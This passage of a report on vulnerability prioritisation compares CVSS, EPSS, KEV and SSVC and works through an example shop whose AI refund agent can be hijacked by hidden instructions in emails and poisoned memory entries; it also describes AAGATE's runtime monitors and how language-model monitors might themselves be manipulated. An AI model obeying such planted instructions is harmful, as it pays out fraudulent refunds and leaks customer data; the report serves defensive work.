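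The methods also implied very different workloads. The top three non-empty bands contained four flaws under EPSS and more than half of all the flaws under CVSS. The SSVC results depended on how much analysts assumed the flaws would affect the organisation's mission and people's well-being. Attackers were known to have exploited 13 of the 600 flaws. SSVC put all 13 in its most urgent category when analysts assumed a high impact, eight when they assumed a medium one, and none when they assumed a low one.

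*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern for a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. SSVC put 621 of 659 vulnerability records in its lowest category, leaving nearly all of them tied. EPSS, extended to a one-year forecast, ranked flaws much as Lockheed Martin's threat score, IronMiner, did, with a correlation of 0.77. The similarity is not surprising, since Lockheed Martin built IronMiner to predict which flaws are in KEV. Three of the researchers work for Lockheed Martin.

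Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because a severe flaw may not interest attackers. Disagreement between two people using the same method on the same flaw is more worrying. For the shop, choosing a method matters more than refining the scores within it. Finding A comes first under CVSS and AIVSS but last under governance, while the 0.2-point gap between B and C is well within the range of ordinary disagreement between scorers. Showing which method is best requires comparing each ranking with what attackers did next, which studies of agreement don't do.

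### Coverage and efficiency

Suppose 100 flaws are open and attackers will exploit four of them next month. One rule selects 50 flaws, including three of the four. Its coverage, the share of exploited flaws it selects, is 75%. Its efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit, is 3 out of 50, or 6%. A second rule selects only six flaws, including the same three, so its coverage is also 75% but its efficiency is 50%.

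These invented figures are close to the real ones for CVSS and EPSS. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compared fixing every flaw that scores 7.0 or more on CVSS with using an EPSS threshold chosen to give about the same coverage. The company gives figures for a CVSS threshold of 9.0 elsewhere, from a different dataset. In the table, effort means the share of all flaws that the rule selects.

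| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency | Coverage compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% | 1.5 times |
| CVSS 9.0 or more | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% | 2.8 times |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | About 75% | 47% | About 12 times |

The last column divides coverage by effort, because a team that fixed a random half of all flaws would expect to fix half of the exploited ones. By that measure, the common rule of fixing everything rated High or Critical is only slightly better than picking flaws at random.

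Empirical Security maintains EPSS, so independent results deserve more weight. The measure also favours EPSS because it counts any flaw that attackers exploited in the following 30 days. That probably includes many flaws they were already exploiting when the forecast was made, and it is easier to predict that attacks will continue than that they will start.

KEV is efficient because attackers have already exploited everything in it, but its coverage is low. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 flaws in KEV and 4,599 in VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which includes all of KEV. KEV therefore covers about a third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue.

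### An independent test of EPSS

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a harder test in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each new flaw's scores as they stood 7 and 30 days after the NVD published it, and excluded flaws already in KEV. They assumed a team could examine only the top 5% of the rest, and counted how many of those entered KEV over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Scores taken on | Later KEV listings | In the top 5% by EPSS | In the top 5% by CVSS |
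|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | Day 7 | 60 | 23 | 14 (8 to 21) |
| 17 March to December 2025 | Day 30 | 40 | 16 | 5 (3 to 9) |
| January to March 2026 | Day 7 | 16 | 6 | 5 (1 to 6) |
| January to March 2026 | Day 30 | 11 | 3 | 4 (1 to 5) |

The ranges in brackets show how much the CVSS result depends on the tie-breaking rule. In the 30-day test for 2025, the team had room for 1,919 flaws, and 1,678 of those places went to flaws tied at 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by taking the earliest published first. A different rule could have given anywhere from three to nine hits.

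EPSS did clearly better than CVSS for 2025. The results for early 2026 are too close and too few to show which is better. But neither method did well, since 21 of the 40 flaws in the 30-day test for 2025 were in neither list. EPSS's efficiency in that test was 0.83%, compared with 47% in Empirical Security's figures, mainly because very few flaws ever enter KEV. Efficiency figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same definition of "exploited".

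Koscinski and colleagues judged EPSS more harshly. They found that only 19.9% of the 1,226 flaws then in KEV had ever reached an EPSS probability of 50% before CISA listed them. Another 22.4% had never had a score. The missing scores are a serious problem for anyone relying on a forecast. The low scores are less damaging, because exploitation is rare and a good forecast of a rare event will seldom exceed 50%. A team could use a much lower threshold. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) summarises a test of a rule that combined KEV, EPSS and CVSS, using 28,377 flaws. With an EPSS threshold of 8.8%, the rule found 49% of the exploited flaws.

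All these results predate EPSS version 5. Empirical Security reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, using the developers' own measure of ranking quality, on which random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. This is an improvement, but the scores don't show how many flaws a team would have to fix to reach a given coverage. Teams should also recheck their thresholds after each new version, because the effort required at a given threshold shifted when version 4 replaced version 3, as Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes.

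None of these studies reports separate results for flaws in agent software, but Martinuz and Ceravolo describe one relevant case, CVE-2025-68613, a flaw in the workflow tool n8n. EPSS gave useful warning, as its probability rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% after 30 days, and CISA listed the flaw after 82 days. CVSS did less well, because the NVD's score of 8.8 took precedence over another provider's 9.9 and dropped the flaw out of the top 5%. EPSS was less help with the Langflow flaw, because attacks had already begun when it gave a probability of 23%.

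A proper test for agent software would take every CVE in products for building and running agents, record the scores on a fixed day, and count later attacks. KEV alone would provide too few cases, because only 44 of the about 15,200 flaws of all kinds published in the first quarter of 2026 entered it within 210 days of publication. Researchers would need a broader record of attacks or several years of data.

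Findings without CVEs, such as C, D and E, would still be missing. To test a ranking of such findings, many organisations would have to score their agents' weaknesses in advance and later report which ones led to losses.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

Teams have little time to act, judging by the same data. Of the flaws published from March to December 2025, 132 entered KEV within 210 days of publication. CISA listed 70 of these (53%) within 7 days and 92 (70%) within 30. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, the shares were 61% and 75%, based on only 44 flaws. The attacks began even sooner, because CISA lists a flaw only after it has been exploited.

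A day-30 comparison of EPSS and CVSS therefore covers only about a quarter of the listed flaws, those that CISA added late. For most of the others, a team that waited a week for scores to settle would have been too late.

KEV also has a delay. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* points out that CISA usually publishes additions only on US working days, so a flaw that attackers start using at a weekend can take two or three days to appear. That delay is as long as the shortest deadline in CISA's new directive.

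Vendors sometimes publish a warning about a flaw, often with a fix, before the CVE list has a record that a scoring tool can read. The CVE Program calls the identifiers of such flaws "Reserved but Public". Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 of these flaws on 5 October 2026, some with exploits already available. A team that relies on the CVE list alone will miss them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

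On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) says the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

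By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation at that point.

A team that allowed 30 days to fix every critical flaw would have been far too slow to prevent those first attacks. A team that waited for a KEV listing would also have started late, even though CISA accepts attacks on decoys as evidence of exploitation. CISA's new decision table would have worked better, because it would have set a three-day deadline from the start if attackers could automate an exploit and gain total control of a public server.

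No ranking could have helped during the leak, when people knew about the flaws but had no fix to install. The sites that limited access, as supporters of limiting agents recommend, reduced what an attacker could reach.

The lack of mass exploitation has at least two explanations. The emergency response may have worked, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit at scale than people feared. To tell these apart, investigators would need to know how many exposed servers remained unpatched each day and how many of them were compromised. If attackers left thousands of unpatched servers alone, the flaws were probably less useful to them than their severity suggested.

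### More flaws and fewer second opinions

Attackers have become quick, but the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the main public source of severity scores, has reduced its coverage. NIST, which runs the NVD, announced in April 2026 that it would no longer try to analyse every CVE. SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

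These totals don't separate flaws that AI found from the rest, so they can't show how much of the growth comes from AI. Cases such as the PHP audits show that AI finds serious flaws as well as producing the low-quality reports that have overwhelmed some projects.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the NVD no longer routinely adds its own severity score to a CVE if the organisation that issued it has provided one. The NVD now reanalyses an edited CVE only if the edit materially affects its analysis. It also moved its unprocessed backlog from before March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category, though users can email to request analysis of a particular flaw.

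Teams will therefore depend more on scores from vendors, who have an interest in how serious their own flaws appear. Many flaws will have only one score, so teams will also have fewer chances to notice disagreements. In the 30-day tests by Martinuz and Ceravolo, organisations other than the NVD already supplied 76% of the CVSS scores for 2025 and 65% for early 2026. Without those scores, the top 5% by CVSS would have included only one of the 40 flaws listed later in the 2025 test, and none of the 11 in the 2026 test.

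To measure delay properly, researchers would need five dates for each flaw: when it became public, when a fix was available, when each score appeared, when the first known attack happened, and when organisations installed the fix. A score that usually appears after the first attack can't guide the response, however accurate it is. The shop would have to record these dates itself for the refund agent's own weaknesses.

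### AI-assisted triage

AI may help sort the backlog, even if it also adds to it. *Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticVM, a system that collects security scanner output, removes duplicates, fills in missing CVSS metrics, sets priorities and drafts advice on fixes. In its best-known result, the system cut 3,983 scanner findings to 82, a 98% reduction.

Most of that reduction came from removing duplicates, since the 3,983 findings referred to only 155 different CVEs. AgenticVM then dropped the 73 that scored below 7.0 on CVSS. Removing duplicates saves analysts a lot of tedious work, but AgenticVM prioritised the CVEs with the same simple threshold that does little better than chance at finding exploited flaws.

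The system predicted individual CVSS metrics with an average accuracy of 89.3%. But a score depends on eight metrics, and if errors were independent, all eight would be right only about 40% of the time. The model may also have learned the habits of whoever assigned the scores in its training data. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy can drop by 40% when a model trained on one organisation's scores is used to predict another's.

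The most important measure is whether AgenticVM made the same triage decisions as a reference set, and its accuracy there was only about 0.30. Arifin and colleagues say this figure is mainly useful for comparing versions of their system. They measured it on one small application and used a 2024 model, GPT-4o mini, for the language tasks, so a current model might do better. They did not test whether attackers later exploited the flaws AgenticVM prioritised.

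*FORGE* (2026) instead uses AI agents to try to exploit each flaw, at a cost of about $1.50 per CVE. At that price, testing all the 48,000 or more CVEs published in a year would cost about $72,000. The agents succeeded about as often on flaws with low EPSS probabilities as on those with high ones.

That result is compatible with EPSS being right, because FORGE measures whether an exploit can be built, while EPSS estimates whether attackers will use one. But EPSS is trained on past attacks, from a time when attackers had reason to ignore flaws that took too much effort to exploit. If tools like FORGE make those flaws easy to exploit, past attacks may become a poorer guide to future ones.

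Automated testing also suits agents because it doesn't need a CVE. The shop has already done a simple version by sending its refund agent 200 malicious emails. An AI system could write new emails each week and report whether a higher share succeeded after a change to the model or its tools. These tests would measure how easily finding C can be exploited, but not how many fraudsters are trying.

To show that AI triage improves on simpler rules, researchers should give a system only the information available on a past date and have it choose as many flaws as a real team could fix. They should then compare its coverage with that of EPSS and a CVSS threshold for the same number of fixes, and count the hours analysts spent checking its work. The model's training data would have to end before the test period, because otherwise the data might include which flaws attackers had used.

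## How organisations combine the tools

Using each tool for the one decision it supports best is more useful than running every method on the same backlog, which would produce several different rankings and no rule for choosing between them. A team can use the AI RMF to settle who decides and how much loss is acceptable, ATLAS to group related findings, KEV and its own logs to see what attackers are doing, and an SSVC tree to turn those answers into an action.

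Severity scores play a smaller part in this than most organisations give them. OWASP intends teams to use AIVSS and SSVC together, with SSVC's decision tree turning severity bands into decisions that suit the organisation. But CERT/CC's draft tree has no input for a score, so teams have to decide where the score goes.

### A procedure in eight steps

The procedure below combines published methods, but nobody has tested the combination as a whole.

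| Step | Decision | Tool that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the agent | What it reads, what it can do and who owns it | AI RMF (GOVERN 1.6 and 2.3) |
| 2. Set tolerance and deadlines | How much loss is acceptable, and how quickly each tier needs a fix | AI RMF (MAP 1.5), with CISA's deadlines as a starting point |
| 3. Group the findings | Which findings lie on the same attack path | ATLAS, plus the OWASP Agentic Top 10 for failures without an attacker |
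| 4. Check for exploitation | Whether attackers are using the flaw or soon will | KEV and EPSS for CVEs, logs and tests for everything else |
| 5. Assign a tier | Immediate, out-of-cycle, scheduled or defer | CERT/CC's draft SSVC tree |
| 6. Order each tier | Which fix to start first | The attack map for choke points, developers' estimates for cost |
| 7. Choose a treatment | Patch the flaw, constrain the agent or accept the risk | AI RMF (MANAGE 1.3) and the design rules for limiting agents |
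| 8. Retest and update | Whether the fix worked and what has changed since | AI RMF (MEASURE 2.7) and OWASP's triggers for reassessment |

The record in step 1 should include the assumptions that later steps rely on, such as "the assistant runs in a sandbox" or "the file store holds nothing sensitive". Somebody can check these claims, so each needs the name of the person who last checked it and the date they did so.

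Deadlines are set before findings are reviewed because an owner who has seen the backlog will be tempted to choose deadlines that suit it. The draft tree doesn't give a number of days for any of its four outcomes. The organisation with the five findings could borrow CISA's figures and allow 3 days for immediate fixes and 14 for out-of-cycle ones. It could leave scheduled fixes until the next quarterly update and review deferred ones every six months.

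The team groups issues by attack path before sorting them into tiers, so that it looks for one fix that covers a whole path. MITRE's ATLAS Knowledge Graph, which Cunningham and Dotter describe, makes this easier by letting teams query the ATLAS catalogue interactively.

In step 4, a team with no logs should note beside its answer that it had no means of seeing an attack.

### The five findings, step by step

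The head of customer service owns the refund agent and has already set its tolerance. An IT manager owns the document assistant. The assistant's entry records that nobody has tested its sandbox.

Findings C (hidden instructions in email) and D (false entries in memory) form one group because an attacker uses C to reach D. A and B are on separate paths through the document assistant. E (the missing log) is not on any path, but the team adds it to the C and D group because the log would hold the evidence about both.

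As before, the tree puts B, C and D in the out-of-cycle tier and leaves A and E in the scheduled tier.

The team doesn't need to rank B and C within the out-of-cycle tier, because different people can fix them at the same time. IT staff can install the fix the vendor has released for B while developers work on the refund agent. If the same people had to do both jobs, C would come first because it is the choke point on the attack map.

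The developers then release one update that limits the refund agent in three ways. The payment system pays no more than £50 on any order unless an employee approves it. The order lookup opens only the orders of the customer whose email the agent is handling, and only after the shop has verified the sender. The agent deletes its notes at the end of each conversation.

| Harm an attacker could cause | Before the release | After the release |
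|---|---|---|
| One wrong refund | About £400 on average | At most £50 without an employee's approval |
| Customer data sent out | Any customer's orders | Only the sender's own orders |
| Repeated wrong refunds | A false rule lasts until somebody finds it | The rule disappears with the conversation |
| Genuine customers refused | A false rule lasts until somebody finds it | The rule disappears with the conversation |

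The £50 limit has to cover the total for an order. If it applied to each payment separately, an attacker could use one hidden instruction to request ten refunds of £45.

None of this stops the model from following hidden instructions, so C stays open and the owner accepts the remaining risk. D can close once testers confirm that no notes remain after a conversation ends.

E, the logging of tool calls, moves up at this point, even though the tree puts it in the same tier as A. Testers can resend their 200 malicious emails and count the payments. But when the new limits make the payment system refuse a £900 refund, the refusal won't appear in the shop's accounts. The team needs to count these failures too, and without a log nobody can see that the agent tried to make the payment. Logging is a small job, so it should follow the release directly or be included in it.

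| Order | Finding | Tier | Treatment | What the team checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and D together | Out-of-cycle | Constrain the refund agent in one release | The 200 test emails, plus new ones written to get around the limits |
| 1, in parallel | B | Out-of-cycle | Install the vendor's fix | The installed version, and signs that an attacker got in earlier |
| 2 | E | Scheduled, moved up | Log every tool call | Whether refused calls appear in the log as well as successful ones |
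| 3 | A | Scheduled | Install the fix in the next quarterly update | Whether the sandbox holds, which somebody should test now |

### The same flaw without a sandbox

Suppose the IT manager moves the document assistant out of its sandbox and onto an ordinary office server to make it faster. The library and the exploit code are unchanged, and A's CVSS base score is still 9.3. But an attacker who runs code through the library can now reach the rest of the company's network, including payroll and the backups, so the team changes A's systemic impact rating from contained to critical.

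CERT/CC's draft assigns "out-of-cycle" to a copilot with a public proof of concept and critical impact. A's deadline therefore moves from the next quarterly update to 14 days, alongside B, C and D.

The result depends on the team rating the impact as "critical". If the team rated it only "significant", A would stay in the scheduled tier, unless somebody also reclassified the assistant as a specialist. An owner who disagrees with the deadline can therefore dispute a specific fact, such as whether the server can reach the backups.

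Finding B may also become immediate. A team would have to treat it that way if it applied one impact rating to the whole assistant, but could leave B where it was if it judged impact for each finding, because that flaw only lets an attacker read files.

A's AIVSS score would stay at 9.5, because the untested sandbox had earned no credit in the first place.

### AAGATE assigns a tool to each function

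Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, describe a software platform that surrounds an organisation's agents and applies a similar combination while they run. They assign outside tools to three of the AI RMF's functions:

- **Map** uses MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance that divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model up to the other agents it deals with.
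- **Measure** uses AIVSS to score risks and a tree based on SSVC to choose a response.
- **Manage** uses the same association's guide to red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

For Govern, the platform runs only software with a verified signature, and every component has to prove its identity before it communicates with another.

Every action an agent takes outside the platform goes through a single gateway. The gateway checks each request against lists of permitted actions and rate limits, carries it out if the rules allow, and logs the request and the response. In the shop's case, this would fix finding E, and the gateway could also enforce the £50 limit.

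Other components watch for unusual behaviour. One profiles how each agent normally acts, and a "shadow" agent uses a different model to check what that agent plans to do. A controlling agent then decides whether to track the event, raise an alert or quarantine the agent. After a critical alert, the controlling agent cuts off all the agent's outgoing connections.

Huang and colleagues give two examples. When an agent in a high-risk tier misuses a tool, the event scores 8.7, and the platform isolates the agent and revokes its credentials. A supply chain anomaly with a CVSS score of 9.3 scores only 5.0, and the platform tracks it, patches it and tells the owner.

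Both scores match the averaging formula from OWASP's 2025 version. In the second example, averaging 9.3 with a factor total of 1.0 gives 5.15, and multiplying by 0.97 gives 5.0. Under version 0.8, the same event would score 9.4. If an organisation installed AAGATE and updated only the formula, the platform could start quarantining agents over events that it previously just tracked.

AAGATE is an open-source prototype. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with screenshots, which don't show how many attacks it stops or how often it would cut off a harmless agent. False alarms matter to a shop because one would stop all its refunds. Some of the monitoring also depends on language models, so text that manipulates the refund agent might also manipulate the component checking it, a weakness the gateway's fixed rules don't have.

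In one of the paper's responsibility tables, an executive is accountable for the kill switch's thresholds, but the controlling agent sets them. A person should set them, because the thresholds determine when software may shut down part of the business.

### Release gates and risk registers

OWASP's guidance on AIVSS covers what happens to a score after an analyst calculates it. One of the two groups it proposes is a senior AI governance board, which decides which kinds of agent the organisation allows, where they may run, and the minimum controls for each level of risk. The board includes the heads of security, privacy and legal affairs, and someone responsible for the business rules the agent applies.

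A separate committee of specialists rates each agent High, Moderate or Low before release and again after major changes. The rating determines how much testing the agent needs, whether people must approve its actions, and whether the board or a small release committee must approve its release. An organisation can therefore stop an agent with serious findings before adding those findings to the backlog.

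The committee bases its rating on AIVSS scores and its own judgement, so it must decide how to combine several scores into one rating. Suppose it rates each agent by its worst finding. The refund agent is High because C scores 9.3. The document assistant can only read manuals, but it is also High because A scores 9.5. If the team tests the sandbox and patches B, the assistant's worst remaining score is 6.4 and Moderate is a fair rating. The test and the patch take little work compared with a full review by the board.

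OWASP also recommends entering each score in the organisation's risk register, with the reasons for it and the possible impact. This suits the combined procedure, in which the tree sets the deadline and the register holds the score for anyone comparing agents or reporting to executives. For C, the entry should include the £7.50 average loss per malicious email, because the head of finance can compare that figure, unlike the score of 8.9, with other losses.

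These are proposals, and OWASP offers no evidence that organisations with such gates release safer agents. OWASP also assumes a large organisation, but the shop could give the committee's work to the head of customer service and one developer, as long as the person who built the agent doesn't approve its release alone.

### From techniques to controls

After a team matches a finding to a technique, it still has to choose a safeguard. Several organisations have published crosswalks, which are tables that match entries in one document with those in another.

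MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) starts from attacks, matching threats from ATLAS and other concerns about AI to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. It does this separately for four parts of a system: the environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. The same control may need different checks in each part. *SAFE-AI* also describes the risk that remains and provides interview questions for assessors.

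The division into four parts helps a team address finding C, because Kressel and colleagues require a safeguard in at least one part. A team that can't fix the model can therefore put the safeguard in the platform, which includes ordinary application software such as the payment tool.

SAFE-AI is a set of tables and questions for assessors, and it fits into the process that US federal agencies already use to secure their systems. It dates from April 2025, before MITRE added most of the agent techniques to ATLAS, including those for changing an agent's memory, so a team would have to match finding D to controls on its own.

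OWASP's crosswalks connect its work with AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. Huang announced AIVSS v0.8 as a joint publication with AIUC-1, and OWASP released a crosswalk between the two at the same time. An organisation that has scored a risk can use this crosswalk to find the related AIUC-1 requirements.

OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a second crosswalk, maps the AIUC-1 standard to the Agentic Top 10 in both directions and identifies eight areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements. These include agent identity and runtime containment, which limits what an agent can do while it runs. Containment is the shop's main treatment for C and D, and the shop might have met every AIUC-1 requirement without adding it.

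OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), the largest of these documents, matches 51 vulnerabilities with controls in 25 frameworks. It can save a compliance team weeks of reading. But matching controls in more frameworks doesn't make a finding more urgent, so the crosswalk can't help a team decide which findings to fix first.

Crosswalks also give a rough idea of who works with the AI RMF. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists crosswalks submitted by standards bodies and government institutes in Japan, Korea and Singapore, by the University of California, Berkeley, and by Microsoft, which matched the framework with ISO/IEC 42001. The list shows interest among large institutions, but not how many organisations use the framework to decide what to fix.

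### How Microsoft, Google and OpenAI rate agent flaws

Companies that sell agents have to rank reports from outside researchers, and some publish their rules for ranking them. Three of these companies treat a hijacked agent quite differently from one another.

| Company | What the rule depends on | Treatment of a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | What the attacker can do, and whether the victim has to click | Critical with no click, Important with one or more |
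| Google | The harm, and how important the product is | Up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product |
| OpenAI | The harm, and how reliably the attack works | Eligible for a reward if it works at least half the time |

Microsoft's rule for prompt injection covers attacks that steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf. Finding C would probably be Critical under this rule because the refund agent acts on an email without anyone clicking anything, even though C's CVSS base score is only Medium. Microsoft doesn't count extracting an agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) as a vulnerability.

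Google's reward scale, introduced in October 2025, varies by type of attack and by product. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one, according to SecurityWeek. For theft of sensitive data, it pays up to $15,000 in either and up to $10,000 in the remaining products. The maximum is therefore higher for changing a victim's account or data than for stealing data, but only in flagship products. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* adds that bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000.

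The companies disagree most clearly about model theft. Microsoft rates it Critical if the model is confidential, while Google pays at most $5,000 for a report of it. But rewards don't only reflect severity, and Google may pay less for flaws it can find without much outside help.

OpenAI's safety bounty also considers reliability, accepting attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a victim's agent provided the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme also takes issues that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It can therefore cover problems like the shop's, which come from how an agent works and have no CVE.

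The 50% rule is sensible for a company that has to reproduce thousands of reports, but it would be bad for the shop, because a fraudster can keep sending emails until one works. OpenAI's 50% and the shop's 15% may also measure different things. If the shop's testers sent 200 different emails, one of the 30 that worked might work every time. The team should resend those 30 before deciding how reliable the attack is.

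The shop could take something from each company by recording, for each finding, whether the attack needs a click, whether it changes data or only reveals it, and how often the same message works. None of the three rules includes the organisation's own losses, so the shop would still need its £2,000 tolerance.

### Common errors

An analyst can mistakenly count the same control twice. The release that constrains the refund agent lowers three of its AIVSS factors, which reduces C's score from 9.3 to 8.9. If the analyst then entered the same three limits as a strong mitigation, the score would fall to 5.9. C would move from High to Medium, and a 30-day rule for serious findings would no longer cover it, even though nobody had added a safeguard. The same mistake can happen between tools. The sandbox already lowers A's tier through systemic impact, so the team shouldn't use it again to lower A's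 rank within that tier. A simple precaution is to write beside each control the one place where it was counted.

**Averaging scores.** OWASP tells analysts not to average scores across findings, because the steps between scores are not equal in size. Among the five findings, the refund agent's three original scores average 8.5 and the document assistant's two average 8.8, so the agent that only reads manuals looks more dangerous than the one that pays out money. If the shop then fixes finding E, the refund agent's lowest score disappears and its average rises to 9.2. A manager would conclude that adding logs had made the agent less safe. Counting the findings in each band avoids both problems.

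A crosswalk shows that two documents discuss the same subject, but it doesn't prove that a system is protected. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't mean NIST endorses it or that either document fully covers the other. The shop could match finding C to a control on least privilege, point to its policy on least privilege, and mark the item complete even though the agent could still refund £900. Sending the agent a malicious email would test whether the control works. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE plans to connect its prompt injection scripts to Caldera, its tool for imitating attackers, which should make such tests easier to repeat.

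A ranking of fixes can become outdated when an agent gains a tool. OWASP calls for reassessment after any material change to an agent's tools, models, memory or outside connections, after a significant change in attackers' methods, and at regular reviews. It also asks teams to consider how agents, tools and policies work together.

The document assistant may follow instructions hidden in the files it reads. While it can only answer staff questions, that weakness is a scheduled fix. If a manager then lets it email customers from the company's address, an attacker could use a planted file to send convincing fraudulent messages, and the damage to the company's reputation would count as significant. If the team also reclassifies the assistant as a specialist, the weakness becomes an out-of-cycle fix.

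No scanner would report anything new, because the software has no new flaw. The AIVSS scores would hardly change either; if the tool is scored at half a point, B goes from 8.0 to 8.1. The team will notice only if whoever approves a new tool also has to reopen the agent's inventory entry and run its findings through the tree again.
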